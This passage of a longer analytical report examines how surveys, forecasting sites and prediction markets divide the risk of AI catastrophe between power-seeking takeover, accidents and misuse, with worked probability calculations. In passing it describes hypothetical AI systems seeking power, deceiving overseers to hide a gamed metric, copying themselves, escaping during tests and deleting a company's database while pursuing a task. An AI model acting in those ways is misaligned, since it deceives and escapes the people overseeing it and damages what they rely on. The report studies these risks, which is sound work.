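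This question, like several others near the top of the two rankings, is about power-seeking, or at least the abilities it requires. The sceptics would learn a fair amount if an AI "autonomously and intentionally" influenced an election, or if developers shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. The concerned group cared about solutions to alignment and about whether five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Two highly ranked questions also bear on accidents. The sceptics wanted to know whether humanity will have a technology that can kill everyone, and somebody could set off such a technology by mistake. The concerned group's median forecast would rise to 40% if major powers went to war by 2030, perhaps because armies would rush AI into use. None of the top questions is about failing infrastructure or false alarms.

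One lower-ranked question came closer to describing an accident. Participants gave the forecasts they would make if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes on the question and 17% after an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. A deadly accident could show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, or it could frighten governments into acting in time. It isn't surprising that people who are concerned about AI disagree about which effect would be stronger.

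The concerned group's answer about alignment may be the most informative for accidents. If researchers found a theoretical solution by 2030 that most people who had thought carefully about the problem expected to work, the group's median would fall from 25% to 2%. Such a solution should deal with AIs that seek power and with AIs that recklessly pursue a flawed objective. It wouldn't prevent a terrorist from using AI or a sensor from registering sunlight as a missile. So this group apparently puts the combined risk from misuse and simple system failures at no more than about 2 percentage points. This limit is loose because a world that solves alignment would probably be more careful in other ways too, and because participants spent only ten minutes on the question.

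The sceptics wouldn't change their 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to the sceptics' low trust in theoretical arguments and alignment experts. The sceptics could instead fear something other than misalignment, but that explanation is less simple.

### Which pathway each argument assumes

The participants' main arguments, including those they chose as the best on each side, fit the pathways as follows:

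| Argument | Pathway it assumes | Does it apply to accidents? |
|---|---|---|
| *For lower risk* | | |
| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm people | Power-seeking | No, an accident needs no wish to harm |
| Deception and violence are costly for an AI | Power-seeking | No |
| AI would need robots and new breakthroughs | Power-seeking | Not if people connect it to weapons or power grids |
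| People will solve alignment and control | Power-seeking or a reckless AI | Partly |
| Many things have to go wrong in a row | Usually power-seeking | Yes, but with different steps |
| Killing everyone is extremely hard | Any | Yes |
| *For higher risk* | | |
| AIs with almost any goal will want resources and survival | Power-seeking | No |
| An AI may learn a different goal from the intended one | Power-seeking or a reckless AI | Partly |
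| An AI may use up what people need to live | Mostly power-seeking | Only if it needn't take control first |
| Competition makes developers careless | Any | Yes |
| Progress is fast and history is a poor guide | Any | Yes |

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four expectations: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. The first two are mainly about AI gaining power and hardly matter for an accident such as a faulty warning system. The other two matter for accidents as well, but participants seem to have argued about them with a hostile AI in mind. The sceptic Blake, for instance, asked who would go to the effort of hunting down every last cockroach, which is a fair reply to somebody who expects an AI to exterminate people on purpose.

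The argument that many things could go wrong shows how a forecast can leave accidents out. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival. With four steps at 20% each, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With three conditions at 90% each, the probability of survival is 0.9³, or 73%, so the risk is 27%. These inputs are invented, but the results are roughly the two groups' actual forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that when sceptics were asked for the other side's best arguments, they didn't mention the one about conditions for survival.

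Either calculation can leave out accidents. The sceptic Hank's steps include building a superintelligence that is "misaligned or malevolent", so their product excludes disasters involving simpler software. Counting those requires a separate chain of steps, whose probability is added to the first. A forecaster who instead multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for survival would have to include "no fatal accident" among them. Giving that condition a probability of 97% would raise the risk in the example from 27% to 29%.

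Some participants did mention accidents. Flint, a sceptic, thought that extinction would require either an AI "relentlessly determined to wipe out all humans" or one "so mindless that it destroys virtually everything for atom reclamation". The second is a reckless optimiser on an enormous scale. Flint's forecast was about 1.1%, high for a sceptic, but Flint didn't divide it between the two. Hank thought that rapid AI-driven economic growth might make the world more susceptible to disruption by AI. Such disruption needn't involve power-seeking, but Hank didn't describe an accident in any detail.

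A few of the conditions cited as reasons for lower risk might raise the risk of accidents. Several sceptics expected AI to remain a tool, which would make a takeover unlikely, but careless or malicious users could still cause harm with it. Stella, a concerned participant making the sceptics' case, suggested that a large community of AI systems with different interests might stop any one of them from seizing control. Those systems would also react to one another at high speed, which is how two automated defences might start a war that nobody wants. No participant quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues raises this point.

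### What FRI asked in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a programme of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. In Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members for separate forecasts of a global catastrophe from any cause and one due to AI. The threshold for a catastrophe was the same as in the XPT, more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

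FRI's summary calls the second kind both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related". The difference matters for accidents such as the war that begins when an officer believes a false alarm. That war is related to AI, but a forecaster could deny that AI directly caused it, whereas the 2023 rule would have settled the case.

Forecasters gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in both mental and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts for an AI catastrophe were:

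| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An overall forecast for 2100 would presumably lie between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely each scenario is, which is hard to measure. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had to revise its first report because of how it presented a question about such scenarios, which asked respondents to predict other people's judgements. The XPT's AI experts gave an unconditional forecast of 12%, but LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields.

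The fivefold difference by 2100 shows that experts connect most of the danger with very capable AI. It is some evidence that they weren't thinking of accidents with simple software, which could happen in either scenario. But faster progress would also put AI into more power stations and weapons before anyone had tested it properly, so the danger of accidents should rise too.

FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. In the XPT, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about catastrophe and extinction. They are slightly more worried than experts about this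 smaller disaster, so their low extinction figures don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

### The reasons in the LEAP rationales

Forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The list doesn't include an AI takeover. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents clearly belong to the accident pathway. Military systems could cause a disaster by failing accidentally or by doing what a commander wants. A cyberattack is usually misuse, though AI agents can also break into systems that nobody told them to attack.

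Forecasters readily think of accidents when the threshold is 50 deaths. This doesn't show that accidents account for much of the forecast for the death of a tenth of humanity, which would mean more than 800 million deaths, at least 16 million times as many. A failed hospital network or power grid could easily kill 50 people. To kill 800 million, the failure would have to spread across continents and last for months, or set off a war.

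The published reasons for forecasts of the larger catastrophe are less specific. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of the population, and some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. Both arguments apply to accidents as well as to a takeover. Warning events should help particularly with accidents that start small and repeat, such as blackouts. They would help less with a false nuclear alarm, because the first serious failure could be the worst.

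Forecasters also disagreed about how much of the total danger comes from AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. FRI also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Forecasters with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the dangers that don't involve AI substantial.

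The entanglement argument brings misuse and accidents into the AI figure, but it can also raise that figure without any increase in total risk. A forecaster might have always given nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and then become convinced that every army will use AI in its decisions. If she counts anything "AI-related", her AI forecast rises by 4 percentage points and her total stays the same.

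But relabelling of this kind probably doesn't explain the difference between the two scenarios. If AI accounts for 2% in the slow scenario and this is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7 points for other causes. In the rapid scenario, other causes account for 5 points. Experts seem to expect rapid progress to add to the existing danger rather than relabel it. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different people.

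FRI's summary doesn't mention any incident with AI agents, and the survey closed about a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Under a separate question, about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system, the summary mentions Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which some forecasters took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. It also mentions there a US government directive, issued just after the survey closed, that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A repeat of Wave 9 could show whether the break-in raised forecasts or made people think more about reckless agents, but FRI planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI.

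### Long debate against a large panel

The 2023 project lets readers match an argument to the forecast of the person who made it, which the quotations from the XPT rarely allow. Riley, who expected people to die partly as a side effect of an AI's building projects, put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. Blake, who couldn't see why an AI would hunt people down, put it at 0.2%. Participants also had to answer objections, so there are written reasons for dismissing a danger as well as for fearing it.

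But eight weeks of discussion can also narrow what people think about. FRI had the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on existential risk from AI that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. It then invited experts on AI risk to answer the sceptics' questions. The debate was therefore unlikely to be mainly about power grids. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people within each group disagree about which dangers are most likely, and suggest that future work examine how these different scenarios affect the forecasts.

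LEAP includes a wider range of people and gives them less shared framing, which may be why infrastructure errors came up so often. But FRI's summary condenses many short rationales into a few sentences. It lists infrastructure errors among the most common answers without giving the number of people who cited them or showing whether those people had higher forecasts for the larger catastrophe.

The 2023 participants gave separate odds for unintentional extinction, but there were only a few of them, and FRI had chosen them for their extreme views. LEAP's rationales provide a ranking of causes only for a disaster that kills 50 people. Its panel could also rank the causes of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If infrastructure errors fell from the top of the list to the bottom, that would be good evidence that forecasters see accidents as common but survivable.

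## Prediction markets and public forecasting sites

FRI chose the people on its panels, but anyone can join a public forecasting site. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and compete for points, and the site publishes a combined community forecast. On Manifold, they trade shares with a play currency called mana, and the price of a share serves as the probability. Both sites have written rules for what counts, and these rules differ greatly on accidents.

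### The Ragnarök series

In 2018 the Metaculus user Tamay began the *Ragnarök Question Series*, on global catastrophes and their causes. The first question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% in any period of five years or less by 2100, the same death toll as in the XPT. Another is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". To count, the catastrophe must result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", according to the rule quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

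A takeover counts, and so do most accidents. If two armies deploy launch software and it starts a war over a false alarm, the deaths result principally from that deployment. The case is less clear if an officer believes the alarm and gives the order, because forecasters could argue about whether the software or the officer mattered more. It is doubtful whether misuse counts. If a cult uses an obedient AI to design a virus, the AI has not failed, and the series also covers biological catastrophes separately. Structural decline counts only if a tenth of humanity dies within five years. A very literal reader might exclude agents that escape during a test, because nobody had deployed them.

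A newer Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), is broader. It counts events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial AI involvement in the year before. This includes the cult if it needed the AI, and probably the officer. It excludes a virus that an AI designed three years before its release, unless AI also played a large part later.

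### Multiplying the two forecasts

The community forecast for AI's share of catastrophes in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* was 25% on 21 June 2026, from 468 forecasters. The latest available forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, which Metaculus listed beside an extinction question by the user jzima (2017), was 35% on 8 November 2025, from 413 forecasters. Together they give

P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, if there is one) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 8.8%

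These figures are seven months apart. Using AI's share on 29 October 2025, which was 27%, gives 9.5%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* multiplied a 33% chance of catastrophe by a 40% share for AI to get 13.2%. The post is undated, but its prices seem to be from around the start of 2025. The two newer results lie between the XPT medians for superforecasters (2.13%) and AI experts (12%), while the older 13.2% is slightly above the experts' median.

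The formula is exact for one person whose two answers refer to the same event. It is less reliable for a crowd, because people who fear AI tend to give high answers to both questions. Suppose Dora puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and AI's share at 5%, while Emil puts them at 60% and 80%. Multiplying each person's answers gives AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.5% and 48%, which average about 24%. Multiplying their average answers, 35% and 42.5%, gives only 15%. The actual forecasters disagreed nearly as much. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that the middle half of them ranged from 14% to 52% on the catastrophe and from 15% to 75% on AI's share. The probability of an AI catastrophe would be about 2% for someone at the bottom of both ranges and 39% for someone at the top of both.

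A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* also points out that there could be more than one catastrophe by 2100. If a nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity in 2040 and an AI kills another tenth in 2070, the question about AI's share could have two answers. A forecaster who thinks only of the first catastrophe will leave out later AI disasters.

A third question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. The forecast was 45% on 30 December 2024, which would bring the 8.8% down to about 3.9%, but it had been 65% on 20 October. Forecasts on the more direct questions are lower, at 2% for AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 (29 October 2025, 76 forecasters) and 1% for extinction from any cause by then (8 November 2025). These can be consistent with the 3.9%, because killing 95% of people would still leave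 about 400 million. The 2% and 1% forecasts are consistent with each other only if humanity survives until 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people.

### Markets on AI wiping out humanity

Manifold has many markets with nearly identical titles. One by James Dillard, listed in *Manifold Creator*, had 814 traders in June 2026. Most of the other prices in this table come from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*.

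| Market | Price | Date of price |
|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Eliezer Yudkowsky's version) | 13% | Probably early 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 (Martin Randall's version) | 5% | Probably early 2025 |
| The same before 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150 (separate markets) | 12–13% each | Probably early 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 (Dillard's version) | 14% | 12 June 2026 |

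Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction highly likely, designed his market to cancel itself in 2027, before anyone knows the answer. The difference between 13% and 5% may come from this design or from his followers trading in his market.

In all these titles, AI itself wipes out humanity, so a takeover and a reckless optimiser would both fit. A nuclear war started by a software error could also count, but it is doubtful whether a terrorist's use of AI would, as in the Ragnarök series.

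No real-money market on AI extinction seems to have been active in 2026, although a small or short-lived one would be easy to miss. Manifold has offered a second currency, sweepcash, that traders could exchange for dollars. The big real-money sites have had trouble with markets on much smaller disasters. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that Polymarket removed the market after a few hours and close to a million dollars of trading. Kalshi cancelled bets on when Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would lose office after an air strike killed him on 28 February 2026. According to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, Kalshi claimed not to allow betting on death, a rule that would almost certainly exclude a market on human extinction.

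### Markets on the mechanism, and what traders write

Manifold has a market called "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?". *AI Doom Markets*, by the market's creator, Kendiukhov, reports that "Gradual resource monopolization / slow squeeze" ranked first and "Engineered pandemic" second at some point before mid-April 2026, but doesn't give their prices. Neither option specifies whether anyone intended the result. An AI could monopolise resources to gain power, or firms could hand them over one contract at a time. An engineered pandemic could start with an attack or an accidental leak.

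Another small market separates the pathways better. Manifold's *What do you believe is the upper threshold of harm* had these prices on 13 September 2025:

| Worst harm AI could cause this century | Price |
|---|---|
| Extinction within a short time by a "conscious/planning machine intelligence" | 49% |
| Extinction by cascading effects "without any central plan/conscious intent" | 29% |
| A disaster on the scale of a global war, with survivors | 12% |
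| Cascading effects that threaten millions but that people can contain | 9% |

The second option, which covers accidents and structural decline, has 29 of the 78 points that go to extinction, or 37%. That figure is weak evidence of how traders in general divide the risk, because the market had four traders and concerns the worst possible outcome rather than the worst probable one. Someone could choose planned extinction while giving it a probability of 1%.

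Prices in such thin markets can move for almost no reason. In Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, OpenAI's price doubled from 24% to 48% between 19 April and 9 May 2026, while the number of traders rose from eight to nine.

The comments are in some ways more useful. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which stood at 5% with seven traders on 16 March 2025, Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in AI takeover, wrote that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone. He thought a disaster that killed half a billion people and left Manifold running would most likely come from misuse, with somebody using a weaker AI to build a pandemic, and he asked, "Would that even count?"

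Under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, one trader wanted to know the mechanism and suggested bioweapons, nuclear weapons or "some unknown consequence of superintelligence". Another defended a price of 14% by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts:

1. Weak AGI arrives by the beginning of 2027 (50%).
2. Superintelligence follows within three years (48%).
3. The transition to a world with superintelligence goes badly (50%).
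4. An AI catastrophe that kills 10% of people goes on to kill 95% (75%).
5. Humanity dies out after a fall of that size (40%).

The product is 3.6%, though he thought the true figure was much higher because the steps tend to occur together. Like Carlsmith's model, the chain leaves out accidents with simpler software, since it can't start without AGI.

The same trader noticed that the market on extinction from any cause had a lower price than Randall's market on AI wiping out humanity by the same date. He blamed the conjunction fallacy, the error in Tversky and Kahneman's earthquake example. The same fallacy may also explain the reversal in ESPAI's control question. On Metaculus, users had listed only one "key factor" under jzima's extinction question by 8 November 2025. It was a possible AI smarter than humans "with goal of wiping out humans", which describes a hostile AI rather than an accident.

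A few questions are meant to count only unintended behaviour. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the forecast was 75% on 22 January 2025. The AI has to behave unexpectedly, and disasters due to human negligence, such as poor monitoring, don't count. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* also excludes incidents in which operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Eight traders put the chance of such an AI killing a million people by 2100 at 78% on 7 February 2026. Many industrial accidents wouldn't count under these rules, because somebody usually ignored a warning, but a treacherous AI that surprised careful operators would.

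### Why an extinction price is a poor probability

The price in a market on human extinction is badly distorted because nobody can collect on a YES share if humanity dies out, and a NO share pays only at the deadline.

Suppose traders can bet real money on whether AI will kill everyone within ten years. A YES share and a NO share together cost $1, and the winning share pays $1 at the end. A savings account pays 4% a year, so $1 in the account grows to $1.48 over ten years (1.04¹⁰).

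A YES share is worth nothing to a buyer who holds it to the end, because she will be dead if it wins. A NO share pays $1 in exactly those futures in which she could also spend her savings. She should therefore pay no more for it than the amount that would grow to $1 in the account:

1 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $0.68

The probability of extinction doesn't appear in this formula, so a trader who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 60% would both pay 68 cents for a NO share. If the YES price rises above 32%, NO costs less than 68 cents and traders have a reason to buy it, which pushes the YES price back down. Below 32%, nobody gains by holding either share to the end, so a price of 5% can last as long as one of 30%.

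The delay alone can distort prices. If the market is about a crewed landing on Mars and the true chance is 10%, a YES share is worth 0.10/1.48, or about 7 cents, and a NO share is worth 0.90/1.48, or about 61 cents. Traders will correct a price below 7% or above 39%, but not one in between. The site could fix this by paying 4% interest on stakes, and the Mars price would then settle at 10%. Paying interest in the extinction market would push the price to zero, because NO would be at least as good as savings at any price up to $1.

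NO bets return less per year in longer markets. A trader who bought NO on Dillard's market at 86% of its face value in June 2026 and held it until 2100 would gain 16% in total, while savings at 4% would grow about 18-fold. Traders can't put mana into a savings account, but they can use it for other bets. Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user, notes in the LessWrong thread *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that NO holders can get better annual returns elsewhere and that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's post calls them "mana-weighted polls". Manifold has at times lent traders their stakes interest-free, which helps with the delay, but YES holders still couldn't collect after extinction.

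Traders can still profit by selling before the market closes. Somebody who buys YES at 13% and sells at 20% after a frightening incident earns mana even if extinction never happens. Yudkowsky's market relies on such trades, but they reward people for predicting what other traders will think, and those traders may be doing the same.

All this makes the prices for 2060 to 2150 hard to interpret. They are 12–13% for every date, which *Probability of AI-caused disaster* takes to mean that forecasters see little added danger after 2060. The similar prices could just as easily mean that nobody finds it worthwhile to correct markets that close so late.

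### Points instead of money, and disasters with survivors

Metaculus users don't stake money, so the delay matters much less there, but a weaker form of the missing payout problem remains. Nobody will score forecasts after an extinction, so a user who cares only about points should always enter the lowest probability the site accepts. The XPT avoided this problem by scoring participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Metaculus has to rely on users wanting to give their honest opinion, and many probably do.

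The other remedy is to ask about disasters that enough people would survive for the question to be resolved, as the Ragnarök series does with its 10% threshold. This works well for the question about any catastrophe, but it can bias answers to the one about AI's share. If AI causes 25% of catastrophes and 45% of AI catastrophes kill nearly everyone, then of 100 catastrophes AI causes 25, and Metaculus stops running after about 11 of those. If the site keeps running after all 75 others, AI accounts for 14 of the 89 catastrophes after which forecasts can be scored, or about 16%. A user who wanted to maximize her score would therefore enter 16% even if she believed AI's share was 25%.

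Scrooge McDuck created markets with much lower thresholds, partly because the sizes of wars, plagues and financial crises follow a regular pattern in which a few events cause most of the damage. If AI disasters follow it too, small ones would help to predict large ones. His markets count an AI that acts maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, but not one that follows an authorised person's orders. Even these markets were traded too lightly to stay consistent. In *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the market on at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 stood at 56% and the one on at least 1,000 deaths at 55%, although any disaster that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

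The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is now part of a similar effort, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, says its questions range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of humanity, so that people can check the forecasts for smaller losses and perhaps learn something about those for larger ones. In early October 2026, these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% for a catastrophe of any kind by 2050.

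Smaller disasters help predict some pathways better than others. Failures of hospital software and power grids range from small to very large, so a record of the small ones should help estimate the chance of a very large one. A power-seeking AI that behaves well until it is sure of winning would leave no such record. Lowering the threshold makes the forecasts easier to check, but it also gives accidents and misuse more weight than they have in a question about extinction.

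## Surveys that ask respondents to name the cause

Only four people traded in the Manifold market that separated planned from unplanned extinction. Researchers have asked larger groups similar questions, including AI safety specialists, a broad panel of AI risk experts and AI systems. It is hard to isolate respondents' views on accidents from the results, because most of the answer options combine accidents with something else.

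### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent an online survey in August 2020 to 135 researchers working on AI safety or governance, most of them at specialist organisations, and 75 (56%) responded. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios". Someone who thinks such a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening could therefore still answer that it would most likely be a takeover.

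These were the five scenarios:

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humanity dies out or permanently loses all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
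- **War.** Humans fight a war that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI. The immediate cause is what people deliberately do, with nuclear weapons for example.
- **Misuse.** Somebody intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

In the table, the means for war and misuse are ranges because only their limits are available.

| Scenario | Does an AI seek power? | Mean share |
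|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Yes | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Yes | 16% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | Not necessarily | 18% |
| War | No | 15–18% |
| Misuse | No | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | Depends on the scenario | 25% |

The means add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some respondents' answers did. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", so the medians add up to at most 82.5%.

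The two scenarios in which AIs definitely seek power account for only about a third of the total, although the respondents work in a field that mostly discusses AI takeover. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the classic superintelligence scenario, perhaps because they had come to expect some other catastrophe first.

Not all of the other two-thirds can be counted as accidents, because war and misuse require people to do harm on purpose. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals is closer to an accident, since nobody wants the result. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* illustrates it with a robot police officer told to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes crimes harder to report, so the recorded rate falls, and then deceives everyone involved to keep them from closing the loophole. As such systems take over more of society,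 it breaks down while people think all is well. This scenario is mostly structural decline, though the deception could be a first step towards power-seeking.

A false alarm in nuclear early warning has no obvious place on the list. It might count as war if an officer orders the launch, but it belongs under "other" if the software launches by itself. Some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and most of these scenarios had never appeared in public. Carlier and colleagues don't say how many were accidents, so accidents could account for all or none of the "other" category, which has the largest single share.

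The word "accident" can mislead here because it has a broad and a narrow sense. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* contrasts misuse with "accident risks", and its example of an accident risk is a takeover by a power-seeking, misaligned AI. The superintelligence scenario is an accident in that broad sense, but it is the clearest example of what the narrow sense, a catastrophe without power-seeking, excludes.

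### An unusually broad definition

Respondents were dividing up a very broad category. The survey defined an existential catastrophe as "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

A reader pointed out that the definition seems to cover even a nuclear war in 2050 unrelated to AI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented it but nobody had built one. Carlier and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Another reader objected to counting "too much" and "too little" use of AI together. If some respondents included missed opportunities and others didn't, their shares refer to different sets of outcomes. This may partly explain why the share for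 "other" is large.

The researchers also disagreed a great deal about the scenarios. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, yet every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. A quarter of respondents gave superintelligence 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. People in government and policy tended to worry somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work tended to worry somewhat more about AIs with the wrong goals. Confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about a fair die). Carlier and colleagues call the results "signposts" and recommend taking them with a grain of salt.

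The same respondents also estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten reports a median of about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%, and describes the median as the probability that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction". But the estimates also covered wars between humans, terrorists with obedient AI, and futures in which everyone survives. A reader of the summary alone would attribute the whole 10% to AIs with the wrong goals, when the median respondent gave the three scenarios about such AIs a combined share of 50%.

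### What leaders in the field wrote in 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

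The question doesn't mention AI, so a natural pandemic or an ordinary nuclear war would count. It is even less specific about mechanisms than ESPAI's general version, which requires AI advances to be the cause. The organisers didn't ask respondents to divide their figure among causes, but some explained their answers in comments.

One respondent expected competition between companies and countries to produce superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so much more capable. Another thought people would give up control and that this would probably go badly "with whatever alignment methods". Neither respondent specified whether the AI would seize power or people would hand it over.

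A third respondent described something closer to an accident. They considered full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and assigned most of their probability to indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Their account doesn't involve an AI that wants power, but they didn't say whether anyone would start the war on purpose or whether AI would play any part in it. None of the published comments describes a critical system failing or an agent recklessly pursuing a task.

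Several comments were about the outcome rather than its cause. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even after humans like today's were gone. Such differences could change an answer by tens of percentage points, regardless of the cause.

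The chance of an AI takeover can also be much higher than the chance of extinction. In the discussion of the results, one reader put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction. Together, these figures imply a chance of just under 9% that such a takeover happens and causes extinction. About three-quarters of his takeover risk would therefore count towards a question about disempowerment but not towards one about extinction alone.

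The organisers also asked which risks deserve more or fewer resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources devoted to the danger that people use AI to take power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents wanted slightly fewer devoted to takeover by misaligned AI. These answers don't necessarily mean that respondents consider misuse more likely, because the question was about where additional resources would help most. Someone could think that misaligned AI makes up most of the risk and still prefer to fund a neglected danger.

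The sample is also narrow. The 25% median comes from people who work on existential risk because they take it seriously. One commenter complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared a cluster of views, and that widely read memos for the meeting had promoted human takeover using AI as a priority risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably thought about the subject before, and that some had probably answered before they read the memos.

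### Misaligned AI against unreliable AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study, asked separately about AI that has the wrong goals and AI that doesn't work properly. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

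Experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

Two of the 24 categories matter most for accidents:

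| | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | Lack of capability or robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Misaligned behaviour, which may lead an AI to deceive people, seek power or copy itself | Systems that fail to work reliably in varying conditions, especially in critical uses |
| Experts with relevant knowledge | 125 | 127 |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic efforts | 9% | Between 5% and 10% |

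The study implies a range of 5% to 10% for unreliable AI with pragmatic efforts, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and only five others remained above 10%. In that scenario, the experts therefore considered misaligned AI at most about twice as likely as unreliable AI to cause a catastrophe, and possibly no more likely. Without such efforts, the figure for misaligned AI was about 17%.

The two categories don't divide the pathways as neatly as their titles suggest, which complicates what looks like strong evidence that experts take accidents seriously. One expert argued that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one, and that losing an aviation authority's records the same way would cause mayhem. The expert also imagined an AI running laboratory experiments that creates a virus while trying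 to solve a human problem. The virus leaks and kills everyone. Neither AI seeks power, so both cases belong to the accident pathway, but this expert counted them under misaligned goals.

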